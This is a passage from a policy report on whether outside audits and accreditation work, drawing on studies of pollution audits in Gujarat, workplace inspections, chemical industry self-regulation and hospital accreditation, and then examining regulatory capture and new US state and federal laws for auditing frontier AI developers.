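| Back-check readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
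| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particulate limit, but 59 percent of back-check readings exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants on the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

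About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with the new system. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, describes this as a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollutants. The evidence is better for water than for air, where the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants on the old system enlarged the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were real.

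The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst plants did most of the cleaning up. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. More honest audits therefore changed the behaviour of the plants that faced the harshest penalties. That is discouraging for accreditors such as ACGME and INPO's board, which rarely or never use their strongest penalty.

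The researchers changed assignment, pay and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors at plants on the old system also reported more accurately if someone had recently back-checked their work. Neither comparison was randomized, but both suggest that auditors respond to checks on their accuracy.

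The parts probably also depend on each other. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks her work. Even when someone sometimes checks it, she has a reason to be lenient if plants can still choose their auditor.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. According to the researchers' grant report, republished by Grantome, the state also began paying auditors centrally. Neither account of the statewide system describes back-checks, and without them auditors might gradually return to their old practices. Duflo and colleagues warned that even with back-checks, the effect could fade after two years if the checkers began colluding with the auditors.

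The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at $7,300. They also tested simply inspecting plants more often. According to the grant report, that was an expensive way to reduce pollution, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

### Auditors of global supply chains

Many companies hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct on working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016; summarized in Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers to study what influences auditors' findings. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had been to the supplier before, had less experience or training, or were all men. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer,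 paid for the audit.

These findings are correlations. Nobody back-checked the audits, so the researchers couldn't tell how many violations each supplier really had. A supplier may have fewer violations on the second visit because it fixed the ones from the first, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways from those that don't.

The finding about returning teams is more convincing because the study of FDA device inspections found a similar pattern and used recalls as separate evidence of what the investigators had missed. The finding about payment fits the Gujarat experiment, which is much stronger evidence that auditors report differently when the firm can't choose or pay them.

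### Inspections chosen by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years.

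The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often tell employers to keep more complete logs, so the number of logged injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer.

The estimates show no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. The employment estimate is fairly precise, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8 percent.

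The federal safety agency ran a similar lottery to select workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. Arnold Ventures, which funded a study of 13,251 of these workplaces, reports that selection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over that year and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time. Arnold Ventures called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

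Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, gave a larger estimate of 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years for each inspection. The gap is probably partly because the 3 percent figure comes from comparing workplaces the lottery chose with those it didn't, whether or not they were inspected. Inspectors visited only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, and they visited 24 percent of the others within the next three years. But the researchers committed in advance to the analysis behind the 3 percent figure, so they are less likely to have chosen a favourable method after seeing the data.

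The federal agency put workplaces on its main inspection list if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it, and estimated that an inspection reduced injuries that kept people from their normal work by about 20 percent. However, the study relied on rates that employers reported themselves, and an employer inspected because of a high rate had a reason to report a lower one next time. The effect was also small and statistically insignificant in the data collected in 2007 alone.

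These inspections therefore probably prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Employers may also make workplaces safer just because they know an inspector could come, and the lotteries don't measure that benefit. Government inspectors can impose fines, so a private accreditor's visits might achieve less.

Choosing the right workplaces to inspect could matter as much as inspecting more of them. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces likely to have the most injuries, which are much easier to identify.

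Voluntary recognition is harder to evaluate. The federal Voluntary Protection Programs recognize employers with good safety programs, and their members have injury rates far below the average for their industries. But Levine pointed out that an employer needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the program's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms can join, so the members will appear to have improved.

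### Responsible Care before and after outside audits

The main American chemical industry association started a program called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but let each one decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association didn't require an outside audit, and it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

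King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. They compared each plant's emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by how dangerous each one is, with those of plants of similar size and type. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the program, and from 1990 to 1996 members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

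In a stricter test that controlled for lasting differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test used only the companies that joined or left during the period. There is therefore no sign that the program made its members cleaner, though it is doubtful that it made them worse.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study period. If there had been no companies outside the program to compare with, the association could easily have presented this drop as the program's success.

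King and Lenox contrasted the chemical association with INPO, which had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The chemical association could make no similar threat, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The chemical industry made outside certification mandatory starting in 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King credited the industry with responding constructively to the criticism and reported newer research suggesting that the changes had helped. Two later studies that directly examined the results of certification were less encouraging.

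*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants inside and outside the program from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covered 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions. Accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest benefit. Plants release pollution routinely, so the emissions result is stronger evidence against a benefit. A possible explanation is that a company can have every management practice in place and still set itself an easy target.

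Nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council also reports that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. Those figures cover only members, so we can't tell from them whether the audits contributed to the reduction.

### Does hospital accreditation save patients?

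Hospital accreditors inspect a hospital's patient care, whereas ACGME accredits only its training of doctors. Flodgren and colleagues reviewed the evidence on outside inspections in health care for Cochrane, which is known for strict reviews of medical research. They found only two studies good enough to include and could not draw firm conclusions, according to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*. One was a randomized trial with 20 public hospitals in South Africa. The other tracked infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, around a program of hospital inspections in Britain. Holt and colleagues noted in their study of Singapore's residencies that a 2016 version of the Cochrane review still found few high-quality studies.

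Another review found 56 articles on the effects of hospital accreditation, but most offer weaker evidence because they surveyed staff, patients and others about whether they thought it had helped. People who spent months preparing for an accreditor may want to believe the effort was worthwhile.

More researchers have since studied what happens to patients. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* counted 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes, five that found no benefit and none that found overall harm. That count probably overstates the benefits of accreditation. The studies that found lower death rates came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and several of them compared hospitals that complied well with the standards to hospitals that complied poorly. Such comparisons suggest that the standards help identify better hospitals, but not that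 accreditation made them better.

In South Korea, fewer patients died within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke after their hospitals gained accreditation, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, with no unaccredited group, so deaths may have fallen because treatment for both conditions was improving anyway.

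*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a stronger design, with a comparison group and adjustments for lasting differences between hospitals. It found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital may have increased. Accredited hospitals might have begun to receive sicker patients, but the researchers doubted that this fully explained the result, because deaths from heart attacks rose too, and heart attack patients are already severely ill. Accreditation could still have changed which heart attack patients came to these hospitals, so the study is better evidence that accreditation didn't help than that it caused deaths.

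Direct comparisons of accredited and unaccredited hospitals also disagree. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* notes that accredited hospitals tend to have somewhat lower short-term mortality, but no clear difference in length of stay. Overall, the research gives some reason to treat accreditation as a sign of a good hospital, but little reason to expect that requiring it would save lives.

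### From pollution readings to judgments of competence

The results on supply chains, Responsible Care and hospitals are correlations, even where researchers adjusted for other differences. The random trials in Gujarat and the workplace lotteries are good evidence of cause and effect, but they dealt with hazards that an inspector can see or measure. A judgment about an engineer's competence is harder to check.

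Two careful engineers can disagree about the same trainee, whereas two laboratories testing the same water should get nearly the same answer. So an outside panel's rejection of some people an employer approved doesn't by itself show that the employer was lenient. If the panel judges all the employer's candidates blind, and the panel and employer differ only on borderline cases, they should pass about the same share overall. If outside panels keep passing a clearly smaller share of the same people, the employer is applying an easier standard. Deciding whose standard is right would take an outcome test.

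The back-checkers in Gujarat also took their own samples. If they had only reread the auditors' reports, they would have found many readings just below the limit. A regulator that only rereads a trainee's file has much the same problem, because the trainee and her employer wrote it. So does an auditor who reads only an AI developer's own test reports. To come closer to what the back-checkers did, the regulator would have to interview some of the trainees again or give them a new problem to solve.

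Auditors' false reports in Gujarat were detectable because so many readings fell just under the limit. A lenient employer might similarly give many trainees scores just above the pass mark. The regulator could look for such clusters in scores it may already have, and use them to decide which employers to back-check first. A cluster can also have an innocent cause, for example if assessors take a second look at people who narrowly fail.

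Paying assessors for accuracy would be riskier. In Gujarat, an auditor could earn the bonus by measuring pollution properly, but an assessor of engineers whose pay depended on agreeing with the back-checkers might learn to guess the back-checkers' opinions, including the mistaken ones.

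## Capture and drift across the cases

Gujarat's auditors had good reason to please the factories that chose and paid them. The overseers in the six schemes also depend on firms for money, information or expertise, though to very different degrees.

| Scheme | What the overseer approves | Who pays for the checking | Who judges | Outcome test outside the firm's control | Renewal | Are findings public? | Is withdrawal credible? |
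|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in British Columbia | Employer's training program | Engineers, through fees; employers lend panel members | Panel that can include the trainee's colleagues | Exam on law and ethics only | Every 3 years | No | Yes, but it only slows licensing |
| Teaching hospitals | Training program and institution | Hospitals, through fees | Committees of mostly volunteer doctors | Specialty board exams | Yearly review of data | Accreditation status only | Rare: 6 of 312 visited programs |
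| Nuclear plants | Training programs | Utilities | Board panel, three of five from outside the utilities | Federal exam, for reactor operators only | Every 6 years | No | The board has never done it |
| Drug makers | Each drug; inspectors examine the quality system | Taxpayers and industry fees | FDA investigators | Recalls, an imperfect measure | No fixed term | Partly, including warning letters | Yes: the FDA blocks imports |
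| FDA precertification | Developer's working practices | The FDA | FDA appraisers | None in the pilot | Never settled | In summary | Never tested |
| Boeing | Company unit's authority to certify | Boeing pays the unit; taxpayers fund the FAA | Boeing's unit, under FAA oversight | Accidents and faults in service | Every 5 years, recently 3 | Partly, through auditors and Congress | Only for one function at a time |

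An overseer that depends on a firm may still judge it fairly, so the table shows where capture could happen, not where it did.

### How an overseer can come to side with the industry

The best-known explanation of capture is material interest. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is acquired by an industry and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", as quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of Stigler's main examples was occupational licensing, which can protect people already in a profession from newcomers. Critics of medical residencies make much the same charge.

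Firms can also gain from weaker rules and lighter enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think firms can agree on this more easily than on barriers to entry, because it saves all of them money, while a barrier helps some firms and hurts others. An accreditor could serve established firms in both ways, with a standard that newcomers struggle to meet and lenient audits for its members.

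An overseer can also favour a firm without gaining anything from it, simply because it depends on the firm's information. *Mechanisms of regulatory capture* (Heims and Moxon, 2023) describes a regulator that receives so much complex material from a company that it has no time for other sources and bases its decisions almost entirely on the company's evidence. Every regulator needs some of this evidence, so using it is not a sign of capture. The danger is greater when the company also controls who can talk to the regulator, as Boeing's managers largely did.

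Overseers may also share the industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. It can develop when officials identify with people in the industry, look up to them or belong to the same social circles. The INPO board members who asked what harm probation would do to a plant may have been thinking like plant managers. But a shared outlook can also come from knowing the work, as it does among engineers and doctors, and an accreditor without that knowledge would miss a lot.

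Finally, a regulator may have too few people to do the firm's work itself. The FAA could not replace Boeing's certification unit, so it had a strong incentive to believe the unit could be trusted. A staff shortage makes a regulator rely more on the firm's information and weakens the regulator's threats, though it isn't capture.

### Measuring capture directly

In *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) studied individual inspectors of Australian nursing homes. They asked whether capture is a lasting trait that an inspector brings from an earlier job, and whether movement between the agency and the industry, the "revolving door", predicts it.

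They found three separate attitudes among inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Those who hoped to get an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and sympathize with its problems. But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules.

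Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on an inspector's situation, and that restricting moves to and from the industry is a flawed policy. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. An agency could therefore become softer over the years even if no inspector's views changed.

A much larger study, *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), used payroll records for 22 million American federal employees and found that the prospect of a private job does affect officials. Officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. An official who may want a private job that involves such contact therefore has a reason to keep her pay just below the threshold.

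In 33 agencies, unusually many staff had salaries just below the threshold. The researchers estimated that 49 percent of staff in those agencies responded to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 a year on average. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and its staff began clustering below the threshold only afterwards. This timing means a quirk of government pay scales is unlikely to explain the clustering.

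The best evidence about enforcement also comes from the SEC, where lawyers paid above the threshold brought more enforcement actions once the restriction applied. The prospect of an easy move to industry had apparently made them more lenient. The change supports Makkai and Braithwaite's view that circumstances matter, since many of the same lawyers behaved differently under the new rule. But it counts against their view that restricting the revolving door is pointless.

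The 33 agencies also issued fewer and less burdensome rules than other agencies, though this is weaker evidence. Kalmenovitz and colleagues noted in an earlier draft that the agencies could differ for other reasons, and took no position on whether lighter regulation was bad for the public.

In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), the researchers also used a model to compare remedies. They estimated that doubling the one-year restriction would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent. Doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials would halve leniency, but would also reduce the number of people willing to work for the government by 4.1 percent. These are predictions from a model, but they favour checking officials' decisions over lengthening bans on their next jobs.

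Other recent evidence is harder to interpret. Miller and Curry (2026) found that federal prosecutors who later left for private practice had been more lenient towards corporate defendants than those who stayed. Hopes of a job may have made them lenient, or lenient prosecutors may have been more likely to leave. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites research showing that members of the Federal Communications Commission who went on to industry jobs increased their support for industry by nearly 11 percent in their last year in office, which suggests that timing matters.

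None of these studies examined a private accreditor. Many of the people who judge hospitals, nuclear plants and engineers in the six schemes already work in the industry, so a ban on taking industry jobs would make no sense, but back-checks of their decisions would still work.

### Which cases meet the test for capture?

To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused much of the shift. It is not enough to show that the industry had a motive or that the result suited it.

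The NRC's early policy on training comes closest to capture, because the agency departed from Congress's instructions after the industry fought a binding rule. But under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the industry must also know that it is working against the public interest. Nuclear executives said a rule would lower standards, and some probably believed it. There is also no evidence that the lack of a rule left anyone worse trained.

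With Boeing, the harm to the public is obvious. There is also some evidence of intent, including the memo about not using the name MCAS with a regulator and Boeing's influence on the FAA's later simulator tests. But there is no proof that pressure from Boeing caused the FAA to delegate so much or to approve the design. An agency can make a terrible decision because a company kept it uninformed, without favouring the company. The available evidence on the 737 MAX certification points more clearly to weak oversight and poor disclosure than to capture.

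The medical case shows a problem with using statutes to define the public interest. Congress exempted the matching of residents to hospitals from antitrust suits. If the profession obtained that exemption at patients' expense, comparing policy with the statute would not reveal it, though nobody has shown that patients were harmed.

The other cases fall well short of showing capture. Ranbaxy deceived the FDA, which is fraud. In British Columbia, there is no published evidence about how the panels decide, so nobody can say whether they are lenient. The precertification pilot might have favoured established companies, but no company ever skipped a product review through it.

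This test may be too strict. Carpenter and Moss accept that it could miss real capture, but think people claim capture too readily. Their nearest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, an abolished agency that limited which airlines could enter the market, and even there they find intent hard to prove. Heims and Moxon argue that capture doesn't require intent, because officials who share an industry's outlook can harm the public without anyone planning it. That seems right, but without the intent requirement, capture is harder to distinguish from an honest mistake.

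Heims and Moxon tried to make that distinction for Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker, Merck, withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Politicians and journalists blamed capture. The researchers traced the British drug regulator's decisions, looking for the effects of the revolving door, too much information from the company, and an outlook shared with the industry. They found some of each, but not enough to explain why the regulator approved the drug and was slow to restrict it.

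### How safe practice slips

To explain why practice drifts, *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes people at work as having some freedom within three limits. If they are too inefficient, the company fails. If the work is too hard, they can't keep it up. If they take too many shortcuts, they have an accident. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier methods, both of which move the work towards the accident limit. Safety campaigns push the other way, but the pressure for efficiency never stops.

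Each step can look sensible to the person taking it. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people in separate parts of the business had made their own decisions about loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. According to Rasmussen, each was trying to save money or time, and none could see how the decisions combined.

Rasmussen also points out that people almost never follow rules exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. An auditor who looks for departures from a written program will therefore always find some. She has to work out which ones make an accident more likely, and the FAA's many findings about trivial faults suggest that auditors can easily fail to do this.

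Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas had repeatedly damaged the O-rings that sealed joints in its booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers tried fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, and that the shuttle kept returning safely. They gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, and she concluded that the accident came from mistake rather than misconduct.

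NASA's checks did not stop drift. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes a four-level review before each launch that was adversarial and open to everyone. But the reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so each level repeated the conclusion that it was safe to fly. The internal safety staff depended on NASA for money and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was more independent but inspected too rarely.

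After the accident, a presidential commission called for a central safety office with direct authority over safety staff across NASA. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, funded by the activities it was supposed to check. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after a piece of foam struck it. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept that too.

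Drift can affect the firm, the auditor or the standard, and each needs a different check. Firms drift when, for example, drug plants slowly neglect their quality routines. An unannounced visitor who watches the work can catch this.

An auditor drifts when its own checking weakens. FDA investigators who kept returning to the same device plant became worse at predicting recalls. The FAA checked less of the 737 MAX itself as it delegated more of the certification tasks. A second auditor who repeats some of the work can reveal this drift.

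The standard drifts when people stretch what counts as acceptable, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings. It can also fall out of date, as the required tests for the blood pressure drug valsartan did. Back-checks would miss both problems, so catching them requires an outcome test or new research into the hazard.

Drift is not inevitable. A 1989 World Bank workshop considered "high reliability organizations", which had learned to work efficiently and safely close to the limit. But an accreditor that sees only a firm's records would struggle to tell such an organization from one that has been lucky.

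### Famous failures and invisible successes

A defender of these schemes could object that such cases exaggerate the danger. The 737 MAX is widely known, while the thousands of designs that company engineers approved correctly get little attention. Carpenter and Moss similarly complain that research on capture has taught us more about how regulation fails than about when it succeeds. Investigators also look much harder after a disaster. According to Rasmussen, they will nearly always find a broken rule, but people at safer firms may break the same rule every day.

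The FAA oversees many other manufacturers, and the objection is right that nobody can infer from one notorious failure how often the others make unsafe decisions. These six cases can show that a particular weakness is possible and how it can lead to harm, but not how common it is.

Some of the evidence comes from ordinary conditions rather than disasters. The Gujarat experiment and the study of device inspections both covered ordinary plants and found that auditors can miss or misreport problems. The nursing-home study, which began with ordinary inspectors, had more reassuring results.

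Failures can also go unnoticed. Ranbaxy's false records came to light because a former employee reported them. If British Columbia's panels approved a few weak engineers each year, nobody could tell from the published figures. Relying on famous cases may therefore lead people to overestimate the danger in fields where failures are spectacular, such as aviation, and underestimate it where bad work causes scattered harm that nobody traces to its source.

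### Why some schemes may have held up better

Accreditation of doctors' and nuclear workers' training has lasted for decades without a known failure on the scale of the 737 MAX. Any explanation is an inference, because the cases differ in many ways.

Frequent renewal, independent funding, published findings and a willingness to withdraw approval may all be useful, but they can't explain why nuclear training held up better than Boeing's delegation. Nuclear plants renew their accreditation less often than Boeing renews its authorization. The utilities fund INPO, which keeps its findings secret, and its board has never withdrawn accreditation.

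A more likely explanation is that somebody outside the firm tests part of the result. Doctors and reactor operators take exams that their employers control only partly or not at all. But nuclear electricians take no such exam, and patient outcomes differ between residency programs for reasons that doctors' exam scores don't capture. Exams therefore probably explain only part of the difference.

It also seems to help when a separate authority backs the accreditor. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom after the plant had resisted INPO's advice for years. The FAA also had legal power over Boeing, but it had too few specialists to take over the design work.

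Medicine's overseer also gets information more directly. Residents send confidential surveys to their accreditor, while Boeing's unit members mostly had to go through managers to reach the regulator.

The kind of work being overseen may matter as much as any of this. Hospitals train new doctors every year, and reactor operators repeat many of the same tasks, so an overseer can compare results and correct a program before much harm is done. An overseer has little to compare a new aircraft design with, and one bad judgment is copied into every airplane built from it. Boeing's scheme might therefore have been riskier than the others even with equally good auditors.

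## Laws and proposals for checking AI developers

When a developer wrongly judges an AI model to be safe, the mistake affects everyone who uses the model, as it would with an aircraft design. The American states that regulate the most advanced models mostly require developers to describe their own precautions. Illinois has gone further and will require outside audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would license the auditors.

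### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

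The law firm Cooley points out that neither state requires an outside audit. The laws therefore resemble the promise that engineering employers sign in South Africa, except that each AI company writes its own promise and the state can fine the company for breaking it. The maximum fine is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

Outsiders can compare published frameworks, but usually only a company's staff know whether it follows them, so it is important for a disclosure law to protect employees who speak up. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who reveal significant dangers to health and safety, according to the Governor of California (2025). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act has no such protection.

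### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It uses the same basic template as the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first reaches the revenue threshold, whichever is later.

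The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits its audit to compliance with the section on frameworks, model reports and related statements, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported safety incidents on time or retaliated against a whistleblower. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole act.

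The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. If the company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor should ask for the test records, because the company must by law follow its framework as well as publish it.

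The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough, so a developer could pass every audit by faithfully following a weak one. The act lists ten topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum for any of them. For example, the company must explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the thresholds. Responsible Care similarly let chemical companies set their own targets, and outside certification had no discernible effect on their emissions.

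The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for her work, though the company may make her read them on its premises and restrict her notes. The act doesn't mention the auditor interviewing staff or testing the model herself. It requires auditing firms to have "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in frontier safety, but sets no similar requirement for the developer's safety staff.

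The Illinois act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to a lot of false reporting in Gujarat. Illinois doesn't license the auditors, limit how many years in a row one can audit the same company, or require anyone to recheck their work.

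Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper notes that the state has no explicit right to see the full version. But the act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some.

Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Published audit findings may worry a developer more than the fine. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives companies a reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to choose an auditor who words reports gently.

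Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and tell them every month what the company is doing about their reports. Boeing's unit members often waited much longer to hear about their complaints. The act's protections mainly cover employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

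### California's voluntary system

In September 2026, California passed two laws that will organize a market for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, creates a category of private assessor called an independent verification organization (IVO). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set out how it will designate IVOs and when it will suspend or remove them.

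To qualify, an organization must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable ways to measure them. It has to describe its qualifications, tests and methods. The agency must also consider whether the organization has enough technical experts and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on its findings.

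Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding. It doesn't have to report what it found. State officials will therefore know how IVOs say they work, but may have little evidence on whether the IVOs' judgments are right.

The other law, AB 1405, covers people who audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. The agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell these audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. Illinois's first audits will therefore begin a year before California's registry is due.

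Under AB 1405, an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while she is auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred her from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The evidence on SEC lawyers suggests that dropping the 12-month ban may matter. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI developer can now start negotiating as soon as the audit ends.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations. An earlier version of SB 813, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a commission to write those expectations as two kinds of standards for AI systems, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The legislature removed the commission, so California will decide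 who is qualified to assess a model but won't set how safe the model has to be.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want national standards to avoid rules that vary by state. The act is still a bill and doesn't yet bind any developer.

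The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the checks depend on a developer's size:

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

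The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The IVO would have the more ambitious job of judging whether the framework is good enough. It would have access to the developer's staff and systems as well as its documents, so it could question the people who made a decision and test the model for itself. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

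The bill's standard for this judgment is vague. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster, it would be acceptable on a simple calculation as long as the chance of disaster was below 10 percent. Many people would find a 5 percent chance intolerable, and IVOs could reach very different answers by choosing different estimates of the benefits. Coglianese and Lazer's warning about vague requirements applies here, since a lenient IVO could easily favour the developer that hired it.

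The bill includes something close to a back-check. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. This power could deter careless work if officials used it on a random sample of assessments, but the bill doesn't require them to use it at all.

An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy. The same could happen if new technology made its methods obsolete. Few of the older schemes address outdated standards so directly.

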